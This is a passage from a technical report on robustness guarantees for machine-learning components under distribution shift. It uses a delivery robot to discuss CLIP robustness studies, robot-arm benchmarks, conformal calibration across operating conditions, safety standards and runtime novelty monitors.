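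The size of the drop is not a fair comparison by itself, because models that are more accurate on the original test usually do better on the shifted one too. Taori and others therefore introduced a measure called effective robustness, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used to find out why CLIP did so well. One first fits a curve β to many ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the original. For a new model f,

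effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the original and shifted tests. If ordinary models that score 75% on the original test score 63% on the shifted one, and f scores 75% and 69%, then f has an effective robustness of 6 points.

This measure ranks models but does not limit how often any of them fails. In the example, f still loses 6 points, which is more than the robot's margin of about 4. The comparison is loose because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is harder than labelling obstacles, but ImageNetV2 is also a mild shift.

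Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness advantage: the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the training objective. Earlier work had ruled out size, since training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one model with the captions and another with the class labels, and found that the captions gave no extra robustness. They also trained a classifier on 15 million captioned web images after reducing each caption to a class name by simple text matching, and it came close to CLIP's results without a language model. They concluded that the diversity of the training images explains almost all of the advantage.

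Diverse web data may simply contain pictures that resemble the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem From High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near-duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, classifying 35% correctly when the data contained nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

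Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed the LAION images most similar to the test pictures and retrained CLIP. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test picture than that one. After this pruning, LAION was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet was. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so they concluded that similarity matters but cannot fully explain CLIP's performance. The pruning was not designed to remove every drawing, so the retrained models may still have learned from other drawings in the same style. The result shows that CLIP can perform well without close matches to the test pictures, but not how it would perform on a kind of image entirely missing from its training data.

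The advantage also depends on what changes in the image. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers on images grouped by ten visual factors. CLIP models were more robust on six of them, including colour, texture and object size, but less robust when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible. A pavement robot encounters the first problem when somebody has fallen over and the second when somebody is standing behind a parked van. CLIP models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's data, but handled unusual poses worse. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend.

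Most of these results are for CLIP as released, but engineers usually fine-tune a model before building a component around it. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and others in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. A component may therefore be less robust than the foundation model it was built from.

### Familiar inputs and the radius

Even if pretraining protects the component, measuring shift from the pretraining data instead of the calibration set would make the radius larger. Suppose that one in 100,000 pretraining pictures shows a pavement from the height of a delivery robot, and that all of the robot's deployment scenes are of this kind. Even if every scene has a close counterpart in the pretraining data, the total variation between the two distributions is at least 0.99999, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the deployment distribution from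 the pretraining distribution is at least log(100,000), or about 11.5. These distances are large when a rare kind of picture becomes common, even if the model has learned that kind well.

The formulas for robust bounds also require a measured failure rate at the centre of the ball. Nobody has labelled the pretraining images with the obstacles a robot should avoid, and a model's results on its own training data would be too optimistic. Many developers do not release their pretraining images. LAION is open, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million of its 400 million images because the other links were missing or broken.

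Broad pretraining is therefore a reason to expect a low failure rate on new inputs, but it does not provide a radius. The engineers still have to test whether their own component meets that expectation.

### Robot arms in altered simulations

The most systematic tests of this kind use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers usually compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a carton of milk in a basket. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of attempts.

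Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from differences in object position too small to see. A high score on LIBERO therefore measures performance only at a shift radius close to zero. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, tests ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of four of them, in per cent.

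| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

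Fei and colleagues turned the camera by 2° to 10°, moved it up to twice as far away, and shifted it around the scene by as much as 75°. They call these changes modest, which is fair for the turns, but an installer would notice the largest changes in position.

A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the differences between models. When the outside camera's viewpoint changed, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. With the outside camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

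Several models seem to have memorised the training scenes. On tasks that involve picking out an object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a model given random letters as its instruction made almost the same movements as with the real instruction. When they removed the target object, the arm still closed its gripper where the object had been. These findings cast doubt on the good results for reworded instructions, since a model that makes little use of the instruction will also do well when it is reworded.

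Memorisation also explains why policies fail when objects move. OpenVLA and π0 failed once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested its policy on five LIBERO-PRO tasks with the objects' positions swapped. The policy failed every attempt, before and after further training by reinforcement learning.

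Real deployments often combine several changes, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running each combination 2,000 times. If two changes each leave 80% of the original success rate and act independently, together they should leave 64%. The researchers report that success was consistently lower than this calculation predicts. An engineer who tests rain and darkness separately and multiplies the results could therefore overestimate success on a rainy night.

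### Blurred images and distracting instructions

A 2026 successor, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues), covers more parts of the system. It applied 22 changes at three levels of severity to the camera images, the instruction, the arm's readings of its own position, the commands sent to the arm, and the scene. Seven models were run 93,800 times in simulation. Their success rates were between 79% and 97% without changes and between 40% and 63% with them, with drops of 34 to 45 percentage points.

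A component's score on unchanged tasks is a poor guide to how it will handle a shift in its inputs. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of attempts at unchanged tasks, but in 57.4% and 49.7%, respectively, of attempts at altered ones. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), another simulated comparison, the model with the highest score on unchanged tasks fell to 73.9% under changes, and to 40.2% when only the camera moved.

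In *LIBERO-MOR*, how well a model handled a changed instruction depended heavily on the kind of change. OpenVLA-OFT kept almost none of its clean success rate when the researchers added competing, irrelevant content to the instruction, but about two thirds of it under the other instruction changes. Five of the seven models kept between 60% and 73% of theirs under the mildest version of the same distraction. Covering part of the image did the most damage on average, leaving 32.7% of the clean success rate, while adding an object to the scene left 78.0%.

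Changes in wording can also affect a model's confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, suggest that "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" may lead a model to different movements and confidence scores. In their simulations, confidence averaged over several rewordings predicted success more accurately. If a conformal threshold based on confidence is calibrated on instructions in one style of wording and customers use another, the scores on customers' instructions may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration scores.

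### Whether larger changes cause more failures

A single radius would be most useful if the failure rate rose steadily with the size of the change. The five difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus can't be used to test this, because Fei and colleagues assigned them according to how often four models failed. Chen and colleagues instead fixed three strengths for each change. The table shows the percentage of the clean success rate that remained at each strength.

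| Change | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 67.0 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | about 68 | about 68 | about 68 |
| Distracting instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Distracting instruction | AVA-VLA | 1.6 | near 0 | near 0 |

The strength of motion blur predicts failure well in two of these models but hardly at all in TBD-VLA, which loses about a third of its success at the mildest strength and no more at higher strengths. The distracting instruction reduces success as much at the mildest strength as at higher ones.

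In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.5 on four long household tasks in simulation, changing the light, the camera angle, the robot's starting position or the sharpness of the images. They set the strength of each change by checking the altered images and starting states, without looking at the model's results. Stronger changes did not always cause more failures. With one camera setting, the average success rate was the same as without the change, but 8 of the 80 matched attempts had a different outcome, so four successes must have become failures and four failures must have become successes. A contract on the average failure rate would still hold, but an operator could not assume that the robot would keep succeeding on the tasks it had handled before.

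The distance between inputs predicts failure least well when the camera image doesn't change at all. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered how a simulated arm responds to commands. The first image and the instruction stayed the same, so the distance between the initial inputs was zero by any measure. Making the arm's controller three times as stiff reduced the success rate of a model called Cosmos-Policy from 98% to 15%, and a downward force of 30 newtons on the arm reduced it to 9%. The images begin to differ once the arm moves, but by then the model has already chosen its first series of movements.

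Engineers can detect this kind of shift by measuring how the arm responds to commands. Liu, Xie and colleagues had the arm make a 30-step test movement before each task, estimated its response from the result, and corrected the later commands. This raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 61.0% to 89.7%, without retraining, on a range of changes to the arm's response that were absent from training.

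For a given model and kind of change, a larger change often does more harm, though performance sometimes collapses suddenly instead of declining steadily. No common scale relates a degree of camera rotation to a newton of load or a misleading phrase. A single radius covering all of them would have to be small enough for the kind of change the model handles worst, so separate limits for each kind, as Felekis and colleagues recommend, fit this evidence better.

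### Changes that call for different behaviour

In all the tests so far that kept the task the same, an ideal model would have succeeded as often as before. Other changes in the input mean the robot should do something different. If a customer asks for orange juice instead of milk, most of the input is unchanged, but the arm must reach for a different carton.

*Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) studied both irrelevant changes and changes to the target object. In simulation, clutter around the edge of the workspace reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98% to 65%, and a band of visual noise at the margin reduced it from 97% to 51%. When the researchers changed the target object in four tasks, the unmodified π0.5 model completed the new task in 2.3% of 800 runs and the old task in 89.0%.

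This model would score very well on a measure of stability, since its movements hardly changed when the input did. But a stable answer can be wrong, as with the image classifiers discussed earlier. A useful guarantee must therefore define failure by the task the user currently wants, as the robot's contract does by requiring correct labels.

To correct the problem, Liu, You and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its movements. The training used sets of three instructions: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and one with a different meaning. The network learned to produce similar movements for the first two and different ones for the third. With this addition, the arm completed the new task in 68.5% of runs and never did the old one. Random adjustments of the same size succeeded in only 1.5% of runs, so disturbing the movements was not enough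 on its own. In the remaining 31.5% of runs with the trained network, the arm did neither task, possibly because the training rewards movements that differ from the old ones without specifying the right ones. The method also did much worse when the two objects looked alike. When the target changed from butter to cream cheese, the arm still fetched the butter in 56.5% of runs.

This study also includes tests on a physical robot, whereas the other robot results in this section come from simulation. The researchers changed the target block, the target fruit, the container or the position where the robot had to place an object, and ran each version 80 times with each method.

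| Change on the physical robot | Unmodified model | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Target block | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Target fruit | 10.0% | 38.8% |
| Container | 16.3% | 65.0% |
| Position | 13.8% | 45.0% |
| All four | 15.9% | 51.9% |

The physical tests showed the same problem as the simulated ones, and the adjustment improved performance in both. But even the adjusted robot failed in nearly half of its attempts.

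### Newer models and larger training sets

Results on LIBERO-Plus have improved since its release. The best of the original models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6% of the altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer model, ABot-M0, without extra training for the altered conditions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, also called ΔWAM, and 85.7% for π0.5, whose predecessor, π0, had scored 53.6%.

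| Model | Success on unchanged tasks | Success on altered tasks | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 10.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.0% | 6.1 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 6.8 |

The gap in success has shrunk from 27.5 percentage points to 10.4, so newer models handle these shifts better, but failures are still six or seven times as common on the altered tasks. If the delivery robot's failure rate of 0.91% rose by the same factors, it would be between 5.6% and 6.2%, above the 5% limit. Part of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark, because developers have been able to study its changes since October 2025. On the different set of changes in *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 succeeded in only 62.7% of attempts.

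The weak points are also much the same as before. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* averaged 58.3% success when the camera moved and 60.4% when the robot changed, while lighting changes did little harm. The researchers suggest that a new viewpoint or a different arm changes how image positions correspond to movements, whereas a new light source does not.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from scale. Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute π0.5's advantage over earlier models to both a larger network and more varied training data, but their tests don't separate the two. *StarVLA-α* (2026) credits the strong vision-language model at the core of its system for consistent results under changes in wording, lighting, background and layout. The evidence that varied training data helps is more direct. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional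 demonstrations with varied conditions, which raised its success on altered tasks from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

That training used the same kinds of change as the test, so the test conditions were familiar, and we can infer little from it about conditions that nobody thought to include. Liu, Xie and colleagues found a case where training on randomly varied arm responses produced a policy that did worse than the original on types of response missing from the training.

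These failure rates suggest rough values for g. If the delivery robot failed on 12.2% of new scenes, as ΔWAM did on the altered tasks, it could still meet its contract with a share of new scenes up to 36%. At π0.5's failure rate of 37.3% in *LIBERO-MOR*, the limit would be 11%, and at UniVLA's 60.3% it would be 6.9%. All three limits are higher than the 4.1% that applies if the robot fails on every new scene. But the failure rates come from simulated arms tested on a mixture of changes that researchers chose, and the harder changes may be more common in a city.

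## Restricting the inputs so that the shift can be bounded

Engineers can keep some of these harder changes from reaching the component, so they don't have to predict how often those changes will occur in a city. Each restriction reduces both what the guarantee has to cover and what the robot can do.

### Ways to narrow the input

The broadest restriction is a declared operating domain. Engineers might state that the delivery robot works only on listed streets and stays in the depot during snow and street festivals. Excluding those ten days a year reduces the robot's working time by 2.7%.

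Keeping the equipment and site fixed removes changes that come from the installation. Moving the camera severely reduced performance in the LIBERO-Plus tests, and always mounting the same camera at the same height and angle prevents most of that loss. If the robot works on a single campus, engineers can photograph every path in advance, so the robot won't encounter new paths, although it can still encounter new objects.

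A template limits customers to a fixed set of instructions. If they choose one of four commands and one of 50 addresses from a menu, there are only 200 possible instructions, and the engineers can test them all. A template also rules out the irrelevant content that reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to almost zero in *LIBERO-MOR*. A closed vocabulary, in which customers combine words freely from a fixed list, restricts instructions much less. Thirty words allow 729 million six-word sequences, too many to test. Adding a language model that translates free speech into the template doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then receives the open-ended input and can choose a valid but wrong command.

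Engineers can also replace a picture with a few quantities, such as the distance, width and speed of the nearest obstacle as measured by a laser scanner. Dividing the range of each of these three quantities into 20 intervals gives 8,000 combinations to simulate. The radius from sampling theory also becomes usable, because in three dimensions a million cases shrink it to a hundredth of its initial value. But, like embeddings, these quantities can leave out something that matters, such as a thin chain that the scanner misses.

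### Calibrating on a list of conditions

If the domain is narrow enough for engineers to list its conditions, they can do without a radius. Suppose the robot works in dry daylight, on dry nights and in rain, and the engineers label 1,000 scenes from each. They run split conformal prediction separately on each set, with a target of 95%, and use the largest of the three thresholds everywhere. Coverage is then at least 95% in every condition. In a mixture with shares π, it is the weighted average

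π(day) · c(day) + π(night) · c(night) + π(rain) · c(rain),

where c is the coverage in each condition. An average of numbers that are all at least 95% is itself at least 95%, whatever the shares.

The table compares this with an ordinary threshold calibrated on a pool of 70% day, 20% night and 10% rain. The figures are invented but consistent with one another.

| Condition | Threshold needed for 95% | Coverage at the pooled threshold, 0.70 | Coverage at the largest threshold, 0.80 |
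|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.62 | 97% | 98.5% |
| Dry night | 0.74 | 93% | 96.5% |
| Rain | 0.80 | 85% | 95% |

The pooled threshold gives 95% coverage on average but only 85% in a week of constant rain. That week is at a total-variation distance of 0.90 from the pool, so the total-variation formula would guarantee only 5%. The largest threshold still guarantees 95%, but with it the robot reports every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20, even on a dry day, when a cutoff of 0.38 would have been enough. The robot will therefore slow down more often for objects such as statues because "person" is among the labels it reports.

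Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove a general version of this result. In one of their examples, a patient's record comes from one of several hospitals, with no indication of which. They build a separate prediction set for each hospital and report the union. If every hospital uses the same error score, the union is the set with the largest threshold.

The union can be much larger than any of its parts when the likely answers differ between sources. By day, a shape in a doorway might be a person or a statue, and at night a person or a bin, so the union contains three labels. Yang and Jin work out the smallest set that reaches the target coverage in every source. It contains the answers for which a weighted sum of their probabilities under the different sources exceeds 1. A source gets a positive weight only if its coverage is exactly at the target.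 On satellite images and medical data, a score learned in this way gave much smaller sets than a simple union, often close to the size for a single source. The engineers would need labelled training data from each condition to learn such a score.

If the robot can recognise the condition, it can use 0.62 by day and keep 0.80 for rain. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) generalises this by learning a function that assigns a threshold to each input, so that coverage holds within every listed group. The shared threshold, however, still works when the robot mistakes rain for a dry day.

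### The extra calibration data

The coverage above is an average over possible calibration sets. The stricter guarantee allows at most a 5% chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold covers less than 95% of cases, and it needs at least 59 calibration cases. With 59 cases, the threshold is the highest score. It is too low only if all 59 scores fall below the 95th percentile of the score distribution, which has probability 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

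If the engineers use a separate threshold for each of k conditions, any of the k claims can go wrong. To keep the total chance of an error at 5%, they can allow each claim a chance of 5%/k, which requires

n ≥ log(k/0.05) / log(1/0.95)

cases per condition. For three conditions this is 80 each, or 240 in total.

The shared threshold doesn't need this correction. If it is too low for any condition, it is too low for the hardest one. But it is at least as high as the threshold from the hardest condition's own data, and that threshold has at most a 5% chance of being too low. All three claims therefore hold together, with 95% confidence, from 59 cases per condition, or 177 in total.

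These minimum sizes give poor thresholds, because one confident mistake among the 59 cases can push the threshold close to 1. With 1,000 scenes per condition, the correction is small. The threshold is the 951st smallest score for the average guarantee, the 962nd for the stricter one, and the 965th if three separate thresholds must all be valid. Most of the effort goes into collecting a full calibration set for every condition, including the rare ones.

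### Conditions that are missing or too broad

This argument does not apply to snow, which is not on the list, so coverage on snowy scenes could be zero. If a share s of all scenes falls outside the list, the guaranteed coverage drops to 95% · (1 − s), which is about 92% for s = 3%. The engineers could compensate by calibrating each listed condition to 97.9%, but they would have to assume a limit on s, which amounts to assuming a total-variation radius.

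*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the deployment distribution be a mixture of the listed ones. Inputs may occur in proportions that no mixture matches, as long as each input is possible under at least one source. This condition, which the paper describes as necessary for informative prediction without further assumptions about the distributions, still excludes snow. The safety company UL gives a similar example from road vehicles, in which a system may overlook an animal on the road if its training data lack that kind of animal.

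The mix of scenes within a listed condition can also change. Suppose 90% of the rainy calibration scenes show drizzle, with 98% coverage, and 10% show a downpour, with 68%. Overall coverage in rain is then the required 95%. In a month when half of the rainy scenes are downpours, it falls to 83%, although every scene still meets a listed condition. Combinations of conditions can cause the same problem. If the engineers photographed all their rainy scenes by day, the coverage guarantee for rain does not apply when the robot operates on a rainy night.

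Splitting the labels more finely reduces this problem but quickly increases the number of conditions. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a road-sign detector whose operating conditions have six features. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. That makes up to 1,728 combinations, although some are not viable in practice.

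With a shared threshold and 59 scenes per combination, the robot's engineers would need 101,952 labelled scenes. Separate thresholds would take 204 per combination, or 352,512 in total. The shared threshold would be the highest score among all 101,952 scenes. At the robot's observed failure rate of 0.4%, about 400 scenes would be failures, and a single confident failure would make the reported sets nearly uninformative. Using fine labels therefore requires far more than the minimum number of cases in each condition, but coarser labels hide variation that can break the guarantee.

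### Generating calibration data for a measured condition

Some conditions vary continuously and don't fit a list well. Traffic, for instance, ranges from an empty street to a dense crowd. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, replace the list with a quantity that the system can measure while it runs, such as traffic density or road visibility. They study a vehicle that plans its path among pedestrians and other vehicles it cannot control, and they assume that the measured quantity, η, largely determines how those others behave. The method has five steps:

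1. Collect the movements of the other road users under many values of η, and record how far a trajectory predictor's forecasts are from the true positions.
2. Train a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into realistic data, to produce prediction errors typical of any given η.
3. During deployment, measure η, generate several hundred errors for that value, and take a threshold C from them as in split conformal prediction.
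4. Add a correction for the difference between the generated errors and the real ones.
5. Draw a circle around each predicted position, with a size set by the corrected threshold, and plan a path that avoids all the circles. Repeat this at every time step.

The score for a run is its largest prediction error over all road users and times, after dividing each error by a constant chosen for that kind of prediction. One threshold therefore covers the entire run. If the planner finds a permissible path at every step, the vehicle avoids collisions with at least the chosen probability. Larger circles make such a path harder to find, so the correction must stay small. Generating only the errors, instead of complete trajectories, saves computing time.

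Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents, with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. In the original environment, the obstacles travelled almost straight. In ten test environments, they moved slightly faster, and their destinations lay further to the side in each successive environment. The researchers measured the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short observation period. The generator was trained on data from only five of these ten environments. The target coverage was 90%.

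| Source of calibration data | Correction | Result when the vehicle plans only once |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | none | frequent safety violations |
| Generator, for the measured η | none | some safety violations |
| Generator, for the measured η | estimated from test data | near-perfect safety, target coverage in all ten environments |
| Generator, for the measured η | calculated from the generator's own error | near-perfect safety, target coverage in all ten environments |

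Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even in the versions that missed their coverage target, because the vehicle could react to what the obstacles did. Generated data without a correction was not enough to prevent violations. The generated errors were closest to the real ones when the generator received the correct value of η, so the measurement carries useful information.

Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed below half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors. Rahaman and colleagues consider that fast enough for real-time use. But one step in their simulator lasts an eighth of a second, so staying under half a second would not be enough for a vehicle that must replan at every step.

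The method still needs a radius, r, but here r measures the gap between the generator and the world at a given η, instead of the whole shift from the original environment. A good generator makes that gap much smaller. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. If they have some runs from the current conditions, they can estimate it directly, or they can calculate a bound from the generator's error at each of its steps:

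W₂(real errors, generated errors) ≤ the sum over all steps j of β(j) · M(j) · √H(j).

Here β(j) is the amount of noise at step j, H(j) is the generator's mean squared error at that step, and M(j) is a factor that grows exponentially with the sensitivity of the process.

The proof for the calculated version has a gap. W₂ limits the root-mean-square movement of the errors, while the correction in the experiment uses W∞, which limits the largest movement. A W₂ of 0.05 allows 0.25% of the errors to move by a full unit, so it does not justify a W∞ radius of 0.05. Rahaman and colleagues also estimate one sensitivity constant from the largest ratio they find among random pairs, which can only give a lower bound on that constant. The good results for this version are therefore empirical.

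For a value of η with no data, the method pools data from the nearest observed values. This assumes that behaviour changes gradually with η. Four of the five new environments lay between environments used in training, and the fifth lay just beyond them, so the test provides little evidence about traffic denser than any in the data. Behaviour can also change while η stays the same. For example, pedestrians looking at their phones may walk at the usual speed but stop without warning.

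The experiment did not use a foundation model. The method needs only scores, so the robot's engineers could in principle apply it to labelling errors, with light level as η. They would first have to show that light level explains most of the variation in those errors.

### Requirements for road vehicles and aircraft

Safety standards already require developers to define an operating domain and match their data to it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to systems in series-production road vehicles. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to define the component's input space in enough detail to begin the safety work. If the component meets its safety requirements in only part of that space, they must tell the designers of the larger system. They must also look for gaps in the data that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and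 specify how to prevent or mitigate those gaps. Their test cases must adequately check the requirements within the specified input space.

In Hawkins's example, the detector must work with British road signs. The images must be sufficiently representative of what the vehicle's own camera will record, including camera type and mounting position, and the data must include every viable combination of the six features. The available data are about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers check that the two cameras are comparable and remove signs that don't exist in Britain. They also find too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones from a generative model and inspect a random sample.

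If all 1,728 combinations were viable, 52,000 images would provide an average of 0.7 per combination and class, far fewer than the 59 needed for a separate statistical claim. The example sets a minimum accuracy for the listed conditions but doesn't define "sufficiently representative" numerically. Rahaman and colleagues use r to account for how far artificial cases differ from real ones. For its generated rain, the example relies on inspecting samples instead of correcting the result.

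In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, explains that applicants must define an operational design domain for the learned part of a system, separate from that of the whole system. This definition describes the operating conditions and guides data collection and management. EASA specifies some of the definition's properties but not how to write it.

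Researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the component's domain from a description of the planned operations, the domain of the whole system and a breakdown of its functions. It uses collision avoidance as its example. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines the domain by parameters and categories of data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios. Parameters suit the methods in this section better because engineers can calibrate over a range of values but can't easily tell whether a list of scenarios is complete.

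EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA (2026) consulted on an Issue 03 that adds further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and more autonomous systems. Issue 02 leaves large language models for later, and Bureau Veritas (2025), which certifies ships, excludes language models from its guidance on machine learning. Neither document therefore gives developers of components built on language models much help with the inputs that are hardest to describe.

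### Objections to relying on a restricted domain

One objection is that people describe domains in human categories such as "rain" and "night", while a model may fail for reasons that nobody listed. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, calls the missing link between such categories and the inner workings of a learned component a "semantic gap". Suppose the robot misses every person in a reflective jacket, and such jackets appear in 1% of dry daytime scenes. Coverage by day is still 98.5%. If a new rule raises that share to 20%, coverage falls to about 80%, even though the weather and light are still as declared.

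An automated search like that of Cauchois and colleagues could find this group without anyone naming it, if the calibration set contains enough jackets. But an operator can't tell by looking whether today's scenes fall between two planes in an embedding space. Human categories are imperfect predictors of failure, but people can use them to decide whether the robot should go out. Engineers therefore have good reason to search the data for groups where failures are common and then describe them in words.

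The system must also detect when it has left the domain. Suppose snow makes up 3% of scenes and a sensor keeps the robot inside for 90% of those. The snowy scenes it misses, 0.3% of all scenes, must fit within the tolerance. The engineers need snowy scenes to measure the sensor's miss rate, and with enough of them they could calibrate on snow and add it to the list. They have no measured miss rate for kinds of input that nobody foresaw, which is also the main difficulty for the runtime filters in the next section.

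The most serious drawback of a tight restriction is that it can remove the reason for using a general model. A simple program can read 200 menu instructions, and Hawkins's road-sign example uses an ordinary object detector, adapted from one for a truck. Foundation models may still be useful in a narrow domain, because pretraining may improve accuracy there, but their ability to accept almost any input becomes a risk to control instead of a benefit. The robots in DARPA's call for proposals could not do their task under these restrictions.

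The delivery robot is an intermediate case. Its engineers can keep the camera the same, limit instructions to a menu and keep the robot inside when it snows without losing much. But they cannot restrict what people leave on the pavement, and recognising unfamiliar obstacles was the reason for using a vision-language model.

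## Filters that decide which inputs the component may act on

The delivery robot's engineers cannot keep unfamiliar objects off the pavement, but they can add a monitor, a runtime check that accepts or rejects each input or the component's response to it. When the monitor rejects either, the robot ignores the component's labels and uses a fallback, such as stopping or asking a remote operator. The engineers can then tolerate frequent failures on new kinds of input, provided the monitor rejects most of the scenes on which the component fails.

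### The contract with a monitor

A typical monitor works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. A scoring rule turns the embedding into one number, the novelty score, which is higher the less the picture resembles the calibration pictures.
3. The monitor compares the score with a threshold that the engineers fixed before deployment.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the robot acts on the component's labels. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

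The original contract allowed the component to fail on at most 5% of scenes. With a monitor, the engineers only need to limit the unsafe rate, the share of scenes in which the robot acts on a wrong label. Suppose a share q of all scenes is of a new kind, the monitor accepts a share m of these, and the component fails on a share f of the new scenes that the monitor accepts. If the component fails on at most a share p of familiar scenes, then

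unsafe rate ≤ (1 − q)p + qmf.

This is an upper limit because the monitor will also reject some of the familiar scenes that the component gets wrong.

Let p be 1%, the robot's calibrated bound rounded up, and suppose that 10% of scenes are new, the monitor accepts half of them, and the component fails on 80% of those it accepts. The unsafe rate is then at most 0.9% + 4.0% = 4.9%, just inside the tolerance. If the share of new scenes doubles to 20%, the bound rises to 8.8%. Without the monitor, and with the component failing on 80% of all new scenes, the bound stays within the tolerance only if new scenes make up no more than 5.1% of the total. The monitor roughly doubles that share, to 10.3%, even though it misses half of the new scenes.

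Engineers often say that such a system rarely fails on the inputs it accepts, which is a slightly stronger claim. If the monitor also rejects 5% of familiar scenes, it accepts 90.5% of all scenes, and up to 4.9/90.5 = 5.4% of the accepted ones are failures. The robot would meet a 5% limit on all scenes but could break a 5% limit on accepted scenes. The contract must therefore specify whether its limit applies to all scenes or only to accepted ones. It also needs a minimum acceptance rate, because a monitor that rejects every scene has an unsafe rate of zero but keeps the robot from moving.

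Hodge and colleagues recommend setting numerical targets in the system specification, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". (OOD, or out-of-distribution, inputs are unlike the training data.) Engineers can calibrate the false alarm rate before deployment, but the detection rate is much harder to establish.

### Conformal p-values

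Conformal prediction gives the engineers direct control over false alarms. They fix the scoring rule, compute the novelty score of n further familiar scenes, and give each new scene a p-value:

p-value = (1 + the number of calibration scenes that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

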